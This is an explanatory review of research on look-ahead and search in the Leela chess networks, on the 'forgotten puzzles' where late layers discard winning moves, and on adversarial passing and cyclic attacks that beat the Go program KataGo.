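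The method works only if the alteration is subtle. If it added an enemy pawn that could capture the piece on its landing square, even a weak player would avoid the move. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes per position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but had little effect on the tiny network. Patching should then pick out information about the position that Leela represents and the tiny network does not.

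In the example, patching has the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late ones. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, since the boards differ at h6 and the policy head computes the sacrifice's score partly from g6. The network's design gives h4 no special role, and the only reason for it to matter is that the rook will land there two moves later.

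The pattern holds across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. That effect averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

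The effects behind these averages vary a lot between puzzles. Jenner acknowledged to Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. The effects are also weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent is capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

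### How the third move reaches the first

If the network uses what it stores at h4 to decide on a move to g6, it has to carry that information from h4 to g6. A single attention head in layer 12 does much of this. Its weights form a table of 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands elsewhere, zeroing the other entries had the larger effect, so the head may have a different function there.

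Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and used them to test whether the consequences of the third move matter. In puzzles whose best line continues past that move, they took the heads matching the piece that makes it and blocked information from leaving the square where the piece lands, except to the square it came from. The network could still represent the move, but it was harder for it to use what the piece would do from its new square. The log-odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece made little difference.

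Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activity after layer 12 and the square where the first move lands. Its accuracy was 92%, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Accuracy can be this high only because each selected puzzle has one clear continuation. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the direction the probe had found often damaged the network's play, but so did other changes to the activity. The causal argument therefore depends on the patching and the attention heads.

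### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square lowers the odds of the right first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect, and a probe for that square does only slightly better than one on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. This roughly matches the newer Leela network's declining accuracy on longer mates, since a mate in four ends on the seventh move.

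The effect depends heavily on where the moves land. It is largest when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player's next move lands on another square, as in the knight sacrifice. It is smaller when the three moves land on three different squares, and smallest when the player captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found the same order for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move and, to a small extent, from the seventh.

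One mechanism thus seems to serve several stages of a line, which is more general than a separate rule for each depth. But it is also specialised, since the head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't.

In both studies, patching the squares of the opponent's moves has little direct effect, although Cruz's probes can read those moves from the network quite accurately. This is not strong evidence against search, even though a good search depends on finding the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much work. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look worse. The same would be true in a real search.

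### More than one line

A search also compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line per puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares lines, so they claim "look-ahead" rather than "search". Jenner suspects that the network does sometimes compare lines. But it could instead examine a single promising line and, if that fails, fall back on a move that looks safe.

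Cruz looked for positions where two first moves each had a probability of at least 30% and a predictable continuation, and where the best line did not end in mate. About 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which Cruz takes as evidence that the network considers both lines.

However, the two lines may compete only in the last step, when the policy head converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Lowering one move's score then raises the probabilities of the others. For example, if two moves have equal scores and a probability of 50% each, and patching lowers one score by 1, the other move's probability rises to 73% even though its score hasn't changed. The experiment shows that each candidate draws support from its own continuation, but not that any earlier layer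 compares the two lines. In these puzzles, the head in layer 12 handled the two lines separately. It connected them only in a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, where either of two first moves led to mate.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. The study broke the network's activity into small features and selected the 100 with the most influence on each of the two most probable moves. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of their combined features, and 1.6% when one was clearly more probable. In those cases, disabling a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8%. The study also found look-ahead in one example position, so that finding is not unique to T82.

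Scoring moves in parallel could still amount to a simple search, depending on what the scores measure. If each score reflected how well the move's continuation turned out, picking the highest would mean comparing outcomes, and the network would need no other mechanism to compare them.

In an unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan, the researchers set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. When they disrupted one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects added together. An evaluation that takes the better of two lines would behave this way. This result is the most direct sign so far that the network compares outcomes, but the researchers never found a way to run the test on many puzzles. The test also measured the network's evaluation of the position,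 not its choice of move.

### Calculation or a long pattern?

p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argues that all of this is consistent with the recognition of patterns that span several moves. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the enemy king is on h8, its escape to g8 is covered, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. The pattern has to include h4, because the rook must be able to land there. Patching h4 would therefore disrupt the pattern just as it would disrupt a calculation.

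Testing the network on unfamiliar positions should again distinguish the two explanations, since only a network that calculates should account for the blocking bishop if its training included no such example. Jenner sees a continuum between memorised squares and a general algorithm, and places Leela somewhere in the middle. Cruz's finding that the same head is used at different stages of a line suggests some generality, but Cruz also says the experiments can't settle whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

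p.b. tried to separate the explanations with 1,895 composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike positions from real games. Each had exactly one winning move, and the policy head chose it in slightly more than half. If the network had calculated the win, its value head should have been nearly certain of winning. Instead, it put the chance at about 40% for the mates that the policy solved and 30% for those it missed, however long the mate was. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero even in solved problems.

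Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that many correct first moves were probably lucky guesses, which the filtering in the original study was meant to exclude. This is a fair defence, but it also shows how narrow the original result is. By Jenner's own account, look-ahead may explain only a small part of Leela's strength, and signs of it are much rarer in ordinary positions. p.b. accepts that the network may occasionally look ahead, in addition to using a large stock of patterns.

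*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) adds a little support for the sceptical view. It studies Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. As the rating setting rises, attention heads in deeper layers have more influence on a move's score. If the network used those layers to calculate further ahead, this shift should be larger for longer mates, but Litman found no clear difference between mates in one, two and three. The evidence is indirect because Maia-3 learned to imitate people rather than a search.

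### Representing a line and judging it

Even if the network does calculate, a search does more than follow the best line. It also uses its objective to evaluate the position at the end of each line. The selection of puzzles makes it hard to tell whether the network does this, because in every one the winning third move is also the move Leela would go on to play. A network that represented only the move it was likely to play on its next turn would pass the probe test as easily as one that had picked the line because it wins. To distinguish the two, researchers would need positions in which the network is about to make a mistake on its next turn.

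In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated all three analyses on puzzles where the network plays the wrong first move (discussed in the next section). They found similar but somewhat weaker effects, so the signs of look-ahead are not limited to puzzles the network solves. But they also required the network to find the later moves once the correct first move had been played, so the likely continuation is still the winning one.

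There is some evidence that the network's estimate of the result depends partly on the future line it represents, and so on more than a count of the material on the board. In the final version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues measured how the same interventions affect the value head, and found that the estimated chance of winning also fell. Disabling the attention head in layer 12, for example, cut the log-odds of a win by 0.49. But because these interventions damage both the choice of move and the estimate, they cannot show that the estimate influences the move, so *value in use* remains unproven.

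The experiments also do not establish the order of the computation. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from a possible checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might evaluate each candidate move by its follow-ups. Both procedures choose a move because of where it leads, but only the second evaluates the alternatives one by one.

Jenner thinks any search in Leela would probably be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, and could work without representing the goal of winning anywhere. Jenner considers it quite unlikely that the network contains a general search whose goal could be swapped for another. In Jenner's view, these results also wouldn't show whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning.

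A more decisive experiment would keep the moves of a line fixed and change only how good its ending is. Blocking the piece-movement heads partly does this by hiding what a future move achieves. But it hides everything the piece does from its new square, so it can't show whether the network distinguishes a large gain from a small one. Suppose one line wins a rook and another wins a knight. If a researcher could edit the network's activity so that the first line appeared to win only a pawn, a policy that compares outcomes should switch to the second line.

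## Why does a chess network find a winning move and then play another?

In one Lichess puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver checkmate on the next move. Leela's network retreats the queen instead, although a readout from two layers before the output gives the capture a probability of 88%. When the network is run again on the resulting position, its value head gives Black a 99% chance of losing after the retreat and a nearly 100% chance of winning after the capture. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles like this in T82, the network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead, and call them *forgotten puzzles*. Researchers can use these positions to compare the policy's choice with the value head's evaluation and with the choice of the search that the policy learned to imitate.

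### Reading a move from the middle layers

The readout comes from the logit lens, a technique that researchers first used on language models. It applies a network's output head to the activity at an earlier layer, which gives the output the network would produce if it stopped there. This is possible because the network's running record is already, partway through, roughly in the form that the output head expects. (A logit is the raw score of an option before the network converts scores into probabilities.)

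Leela's network needs a modified lens because it rescales the record itself after every addition, whereas many language models rescale only a copy. An unmodified lens would therefore send activity from a middle layer to the policy head without the rescaling that normally comes in between. Sandmann and colleagues pass the activity through the remaining layers but replace everything those layers would add with zero. The rescaling steps still run, without their constant offsets. The policy head then reads all 64 squares as usual and gives a probability for every legal move. Keeping the offsets changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

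Some versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer. That would be a poor choice here because training the translator to reproduce the final output tends to remove the disagreements under study.

The layers' policies get stronger with depth. In a tournament, the policy read from the input was rated 351, and the policies from layers 5, 10, 12 and 13 were rated 993, 1,082, 1,356 and 1,670. The full network, which includes the final layer, 14, was rated 2,268. The final layer therefore adds about 600 points, so its improvements in other positions outweigh its mistakes on forgotten puzzles.

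### Which puzzles count as forgotten

Sandmann and colleagues filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They kept puzzles in which a weaker network gave the right first move less than 5% probability and the opponent's reply more than 70%, and excluded mates in one. A puzzle counted as forgotten if the right first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could finish the line if given the first move.

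This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and about half of those checkmates are mates in two. More than three quarters of the right moves give check, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also tested four other Leela networks of various sizes and generations, and all of them forgot some solutions.

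The winning move can rank first at an early layer before the network has worked out that it wins. In the queen puzzle, the winning capture already had 46% probability after layer 0, but the three next-ranked moves were also queen captures, and all three lose. The early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the right moves are captures, so some of the early correct answers are probably luck.

The evidence that look-ahead contributes is stronger for the late layers. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed signs of look-ahead and the right move still led at layer 13. They then cut one entry in a layer 12 attention head, the entry that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries instead. Cruz had identified other heads that carry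 such information, and cutting the matching entry in one of them as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore operates in these puzzles much as it does in solved ones, but the experiment doesn't show that look-ahead found the right move in all 8,648.

### Policy, value head and search on the same positions

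Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every puzzle, using the settings that had generated the network's training data, to find out what the network would have been trained to play. On the forgotten puzzles, the search stopped after a median of 861 visits.

| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability for the right move (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
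| Share of search visits on the right move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Value head's chance of winning, before the move (mean) | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value head's chance of winning, after the right move (mean) | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The search gave the right move the most visits in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. Every legal move in the starting position gets at least one visit, however low its prior, because these settings treat it as a certain win until the search tries it. Stockfish confirmed that the right move also wins in the 49 puzzles where the search chose another. The puzzle positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the target would have given the winning move the most weight, so the error doesn't come from a search that favors the wrong move.

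The value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. However, this comparison takes two further runs of the network, each with a move already made. In the puzzle position itself, the value head rates a loss as more likely than a win. It detects the win only after the right move has been made, which is too late to help a policy that runs only once. This helps explain why, in the earlier ratings, a player that used the value head to look one move ahead beat the policy head.

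Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the policy and value heads are consistent by averaging the value head's estimates for the positions after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probability for each move. This gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. They conclude that the value head has learned the value of the policy's own play. However, the value head was trained on games played with search, which would have found nearly all of these wins, so an accurate forecast should be much higher. The value head seems to share the policy's mistake, perhaps because both take their input from the same final layer. Grupen and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in small games, where the policy chose a winning move and the value head predicted a loss.

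### What the mismatch means for the four claims

*Same behaviour* fails on the forgotten puzzles, but that claim is about familiar positions, and the puzzle positions are unusual. The puzzles are stronger evidence against *value in the outputs*. In the queen puzzle, the three most probable moves all lose and the mating move has a probability of 5.8%, so anyone who read the probabilities as values would rank the losing moves above the winning one.

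The result for *value inside* is mixed. The network's estimate of the outcome is usually accurate once the winning move has been played. Before that, the network represents moves from the winning line, but its estimate does not reflect where the line leads. The later layers may therefore be overriding a promising continuation that the network has never evaluated as a win.

In 97.0% of these puzzles, the estimates that the value head gives after each move favour the right move over the one the policy chose. The policy is therefore not choosing by those estimates, and that form of *value in use* fails. The policy could still be comparing cruder estimates formed within a single pass, in which case it has the right objective but poor judgement. Or it could have learned to prefer certain kinds of moves without comparing outcomes. A wrong objective such as prolonging the game is unlikely, because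 the network goes on to give checkmate once the first move has been played.

About 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, which an inner search should solve easily. These failures therefore favour the sceptics' account of how the policy makes its final choice, even though parts of a look-ahead mechanism are active in the same puzzles.

### A late preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, they used four terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. For each layer they computed the average change in a term c over all legal moves m, weighted by that layer's move probabilities:

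Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)].

Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and an attacking move reduces it by 30. A layer that gives the quiet move a 30% probability and the attacking move 70% scores 6 − 21 = −15. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the score is 16 − 6 = +10. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

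To test whether this shift causes the errors, they changed the activity directly, a technique called steering. They found the direction in layer 13's activity that most increases the output's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activity the opposite way on every square by half its average size. They had chosen this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding those that also appeared in the general set.

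Steering might help on puzzles whatever caused the errors, because puzzles reward bold moves. The study's percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It also makes the network bolder in general, which could hurt it in ordinary games. Miłosz and colleagues saw that effect when they trained another Leela network on puzzles.

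Three controls suggest that safety is still part of the cause. First, random directions helped much less. Second, when the researchers selected the best of all Stockfish's terms on half of the puzzles and tested it on the rest, a safety term won in all 200 random splits. Finally, they checked whether the safety terms help only because they mark captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. All four safety terms improved results more than that would predict, though the player's own king safety did so only slightly.

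An early-steering experiment gives the clearest sign of an override. Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network toward attack at layer 2, which led it to solve some puzzles it had otherwise failed. In those puzzles, the right move's probability barely changed in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in its log-odds appeared in the final layer, where steering had weakened the shift away from the right move.

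### Caution, chance or an unreliable lens

Preferring safe moves can be sensible for a player that can't check a sacrifice. Suppose it judges that a sacrifice wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses. The sacrifice is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so a quiet move that draws is better. This fits one forgotten puzzle, where the probability of the winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% in the output, and Stockfish rates the two quieter rook moves that replace it as about equal for both sides. In the queen puzzle, however, the safe-looking retreats lose. The risk of a later mistake doesn't justify caution either, because the puzzles were selected so that the network favours every later move of the line.

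Judging by the training loss, the final layer's changes seem to help on average. They raise the mean cross-entropy with the search's target from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles, but lower it from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. Weighted by the size of the two sets, the mean falls from 1.21 to 0.98, so the final layer brings the policy closer to the search overall, even on these tactical puzzles. One would expect imitation to produce a preference that helps in most positions and fails in a minority, and the policy could have such a preference without estimating the outcome of the particular sacrifice.

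Chance also accounts for some forgotten puzzles. When two imperfect players attempt the same puzzles, the weaker one will solve some that the stronger one misses, and here the output is compared with many earlier readouts. The right move ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles. The lens may also add errors, because the middle layers normally feed later layers, not the policy head.

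But chance and a faulty lens wouldn't easily explain why the errors are concentrated so late in the network. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, so the last feed-forward step alone displaces it. This readout skips only that one step, so it is much less vulnerable to the lens's weaknesses than a readout from layer 3 or 4.

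Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements the preference for safety. They ran the causal tests on only one network, and Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents. Those terms also evaluate only the position one move later, so they could count a winning sacrifice as unsafe.

### Adding the search back

The full engine corrects most of these errors quickly. Sandmann and colleagues ran it with its normal settings and counted how often it played the right first move. They also tried a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13 and its value estimates from the full network.

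| Positions searched | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The results for a single position partly reflect how the puzzles were selected, since a forgotten puzzle is by definition one the normal policy gets wrong. With more search, the engine reaches the position after the winning move, and the value head usually rates it as good. The normal policy still delays this by directing the early search to other moves. On the solved puzzles, which the normal policy always gets right without search, its advantage over the layer 13 policy almost disappears by the time the engine has searched 32 positions. The experiment did not include ordinary games,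 so it doesn't show that layer 13 is the better guide there.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a similar bias could be harder to correct in language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Leela's search can try a move to which the policy gives a low probability and find that it is good, but this kind of training can only reinforce solutions that the model produces. If a model produces the right approach once in a thousand attempts and training samples eight answers per question, the approach appears for less than 1% of such questions. The chess experiments don't test this prediction.

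## What do the attacks on superhuman Go programs show?

In the forgotten chess puzzles, search corrected nearly every error because the value head usually gave a good estimate once the winning move was on the board. Wang and colleagues found two attacks that beat KataGo and are a harder test of this kind of correction. A few dozen visits per move stop one attack, but the other still wins most games when KataGo uses ten million. In each case, the effect of search depends on how soon it reaches a position that can be scored under the rules.

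### The rules that matter

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes its stones. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

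Under area scoring, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in a region that borders only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. White gets a bonus, here 6.5 points, for moving second.

At the end of a game, human players usually agree on which stones could not survive further play and remove these "dead" stones before counting. Matches between programs need an automatic rule. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which removes a player's stones only if they are enclosed by opposing groups that could not be captured even if the opponent passed every turn.

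### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with a variant of AlphaZero's method. An adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learns only from the positions where it is to move. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it samples a move from KataGo's policy head. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the network's parameters. The adversary's own network starts out random, and it faces stronger versions of KataGo as it starts to win.

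The researchers measured each adversary's win rate and the computing power used to train it, because a program trained for longer than KataGo might win just by being better at Go. Training the adversary for the passing attack took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Training the one for the second attack, called the cyclic attack, took 14.0%, although an earlier version trained with 7.6% won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

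Neither adversary is good at Go. Both lost to a researcher who was a novice at the game. The cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It must therefore beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

### Passing while behind

In the passing attack, the adversary encloses one corner and scatters some stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo passes before capturing those stones. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

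Suppose the adversary plays Black and has 30 stones around a corner with 75 empty points. It has another 20 stones scattered through the rest of the board, where KataGo has 50 stones and 186 points are empty. If that empty area touches both colours, neither player scores it, so Black wins by 125 to 56.5. If KataGo had first captured the 20 stones, it would have won by 262.5 to 105.

The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and it won because KataGo passed. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,600 games.

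A small amount of search also stops the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3%, partly because the adversary's own search still modeled KataGo as playing directly from its policy. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16. At 32 visits, neither adversary could exploit KataGo.

Search works quickly here because the end of the game is only two moves away. Suppose the value head rates the position after KataGo's pass at +0.99. If the search then tries the opponent's pass three times, the game ends in a loss each time, scored as −1, and the average for passing falls to about −0.5. Any other move that still looks like a win now scores higher. With only a few visits, the search may not try the opponent's pass, which would explain why 8 visits are not always enough.

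This correction does not require an accurate value head, and KataGo's was badly wrong. After KataGo's last move, the value head gave KataGo more than a 99.5% chance of winning in each of the 250 games. KataGo also predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The policy and the estimate of the outcome were both wrong, and the search corrected them by reaching a finished game, so the passing attack does not show a mistaken policy overruling a sound estimate.

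### Is it only a quirk of the scoring?

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that players normally remove dead stones before counting, and that the adversary would lose if dead stones were removed here. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players made a similar objection.

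Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had been trained on and was set to use. KataGo trained under a variety of rules, which its network receives as an input, and these rules were at least as common in training as any others. KataGo has optional features that make it pass more readily against people, but the researchers had turned them off. Gleave and colleagues add that KataGo has no built-in model of how people play, so its immunity to the attack under human rules is largely luck.

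The reply convincingly shows that KataGo made a mistake, since the objective of its search was to win under the rules in force. The objection still limits what the attack shows about KataGo's skill, because KataGo had built a position that humans would score as a win. The technicality is useful for studying inheritance because the same board is a win under one convention and a loss under another, so a policy that chose moves by their outcome would need to take the rules into account.

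### Was the pass a cached output?

A commenter in the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* suggests that KataGo had not learned to recognise instantly every kind of position where passing is dangerous. This is plausible because, under the rules, stray enemy stones are harmless if the groups around them are completely safe, but otherwise they can make a player lose the whole surrounding area. Two positions that look very similar can therefore require opposite decisions about passing.

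KataGo's full training searches used between 600 and 1,500 visits, far more than the 32 that defeat this attack, so they probably would not have chosen to pass in positions like these. The policy was therefore probably generalizing from similar-looking positions in which passing was right, rather than reproducing what a search had chosen in the same kind of position.

Much cruder attacks support this explanation. A smaller network from earlier in KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. The network became much harder to beat when it searched with four or more visits, and the random player never won once the researchers banned early passing. A network that plays good Go but loses to random moves by passing too early seems to be following a rule of thumb about when a game is over.

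The policy may instead have compared outcomes using the same mistaken estimate as the value head, in which case passing would have appeared safe. Researchers could test this with KataGo's rules input by keeping the board fixed, switching between rules under which the pass wins and rules under which it loses, and recording the probability of passing. If the value head's forecast changed but the probability of passing did not, the policy would probably be following a habit. If neither changed, the test would not distinguish the explanations.

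### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan and colleagues tested whether harmless changes to the board could make a Go program blunder. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones in settled territory, using KataGo with 800 visits to check that the stones hardly affected either side's chances. They then looked for cases in which the program under test switched from a good move to one that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

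By adding two stones, they found such a case in all 19 test games when KataGo used 1 to 25 visits, and in 68% of the games at 50 visits. A short search helps less here than against the passing attack. If the policy gives the right move a very low prior, the search may barely try it, and the end of the game is too far away for the search to reveal the mistake.

Many of the errors occurred because the policy relied too heavily on the most recent move, which is part of the network's input. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy's output over two orderings of the same moves, the share of games in which a one-stone attack succeeded fell from 84% to 58%. The order in which the stones were played normally doesn't affect which move is best, so a policy that reacts to it is probably using the last move partly as a cue for where to play.

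Wang and colleagues point out that these positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. The errors therefore show how the policy behaves on unfamiliar inputs, not how often it blunders in real games.

Lan and colleagues also attacked the value heads separately, adding one stone and looking for errors of at least 70 percentage points. KataGo's value head made such an error in 86% of games, compared with 70% for Leela Zero's. The order was reversed for the policy heads, with 55% for KataGo and 75% for Leela Zero. If each policy depended heavily on its value head's estimate, the program with the more fragile value head would probably also have the more fragile policy. The reversal is therefore evidence against such a dependence, but it is weak because the two attacks may have succeeded in different positions.

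### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against a version of KataGo that could not pass early. This adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring with simple moves, but it plays elsewhere.

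| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The ban on early passing applied only in the first two rows, but it makes little difference. Without the ban, the adversary used only 600 visits per move and won 97.3% of games against a victim using 4,096. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

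For most of a game that it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings back and forth several times first. The adversary's estimate changes more gradually and is less confident.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning can stay high for many moves after its position has become hopeless. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo had a win probability above 90% before the tenth move. It could have saved its ring at any time until move 189 with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find.

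### Why more search helps only slowly

To see how much search KataGo would have needed to win, the expert chose ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The researchers then ran longer searches on these positions and recorded whether the top-rated move won, lost or only postponed the decision.

| Visits | Winning move | Postponing move | Losing move |
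|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Longer searches clearly help, but these games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits per move. KataGo has to look further ahead to avoid the final version's traps. In samples of 25 games, its last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand when it used less search and 8.4 moves beforehand when it used ten million visits per move. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

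Even with a billion visits, a search can misjudge a capture only eight moves away if the value head rates nearly every continuation as a win. The values then barely distinguish one line from another, so the search divides its visits roughly according to the priors. Suppose the capture requires four particular moves by the adversary and the network gives each a probability of 1%. Only about one try in 100 million would follow all four. The search would eventually discover the problem, but until then nearly every result it averaged would repeat the value head's mistake.

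The important difference between the two attacks is therefore how far ahead the search must look to find evidence that the value head is wrong. After a premature pass, it can reach the end of the game on the next move. In the cyclic attack, it must find the capture, or a position close enough to the capture for the value head's estimate to reflect the danger. Until then, the search chooses the moves with the highest estimated chance of winning, and those estimates are wrong.

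### Activity inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. They made one position in each pair from the other by breaking the ring, either by moving one stone or by changing the colour of one or two. These changes hardly affected the score and did not affect which groups were safe or which moves were best. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in at least one pair very differently.

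The researchers examined about 40 layers. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference. The same channels also stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later version trained on cyclic positions. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual change.

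The channels therefore respond to something about complete rings, but the researchers did not edit them, so nobody knows whether they cause the misjudgement. Because the networks with and without the extra training already differed noticeably from around layer 21, Wang and colleagues suggest that the channels at layer 26 may be affected by the problem without being its root cause.

### People can use the attack too

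One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the researcher beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public server. The researcher even beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

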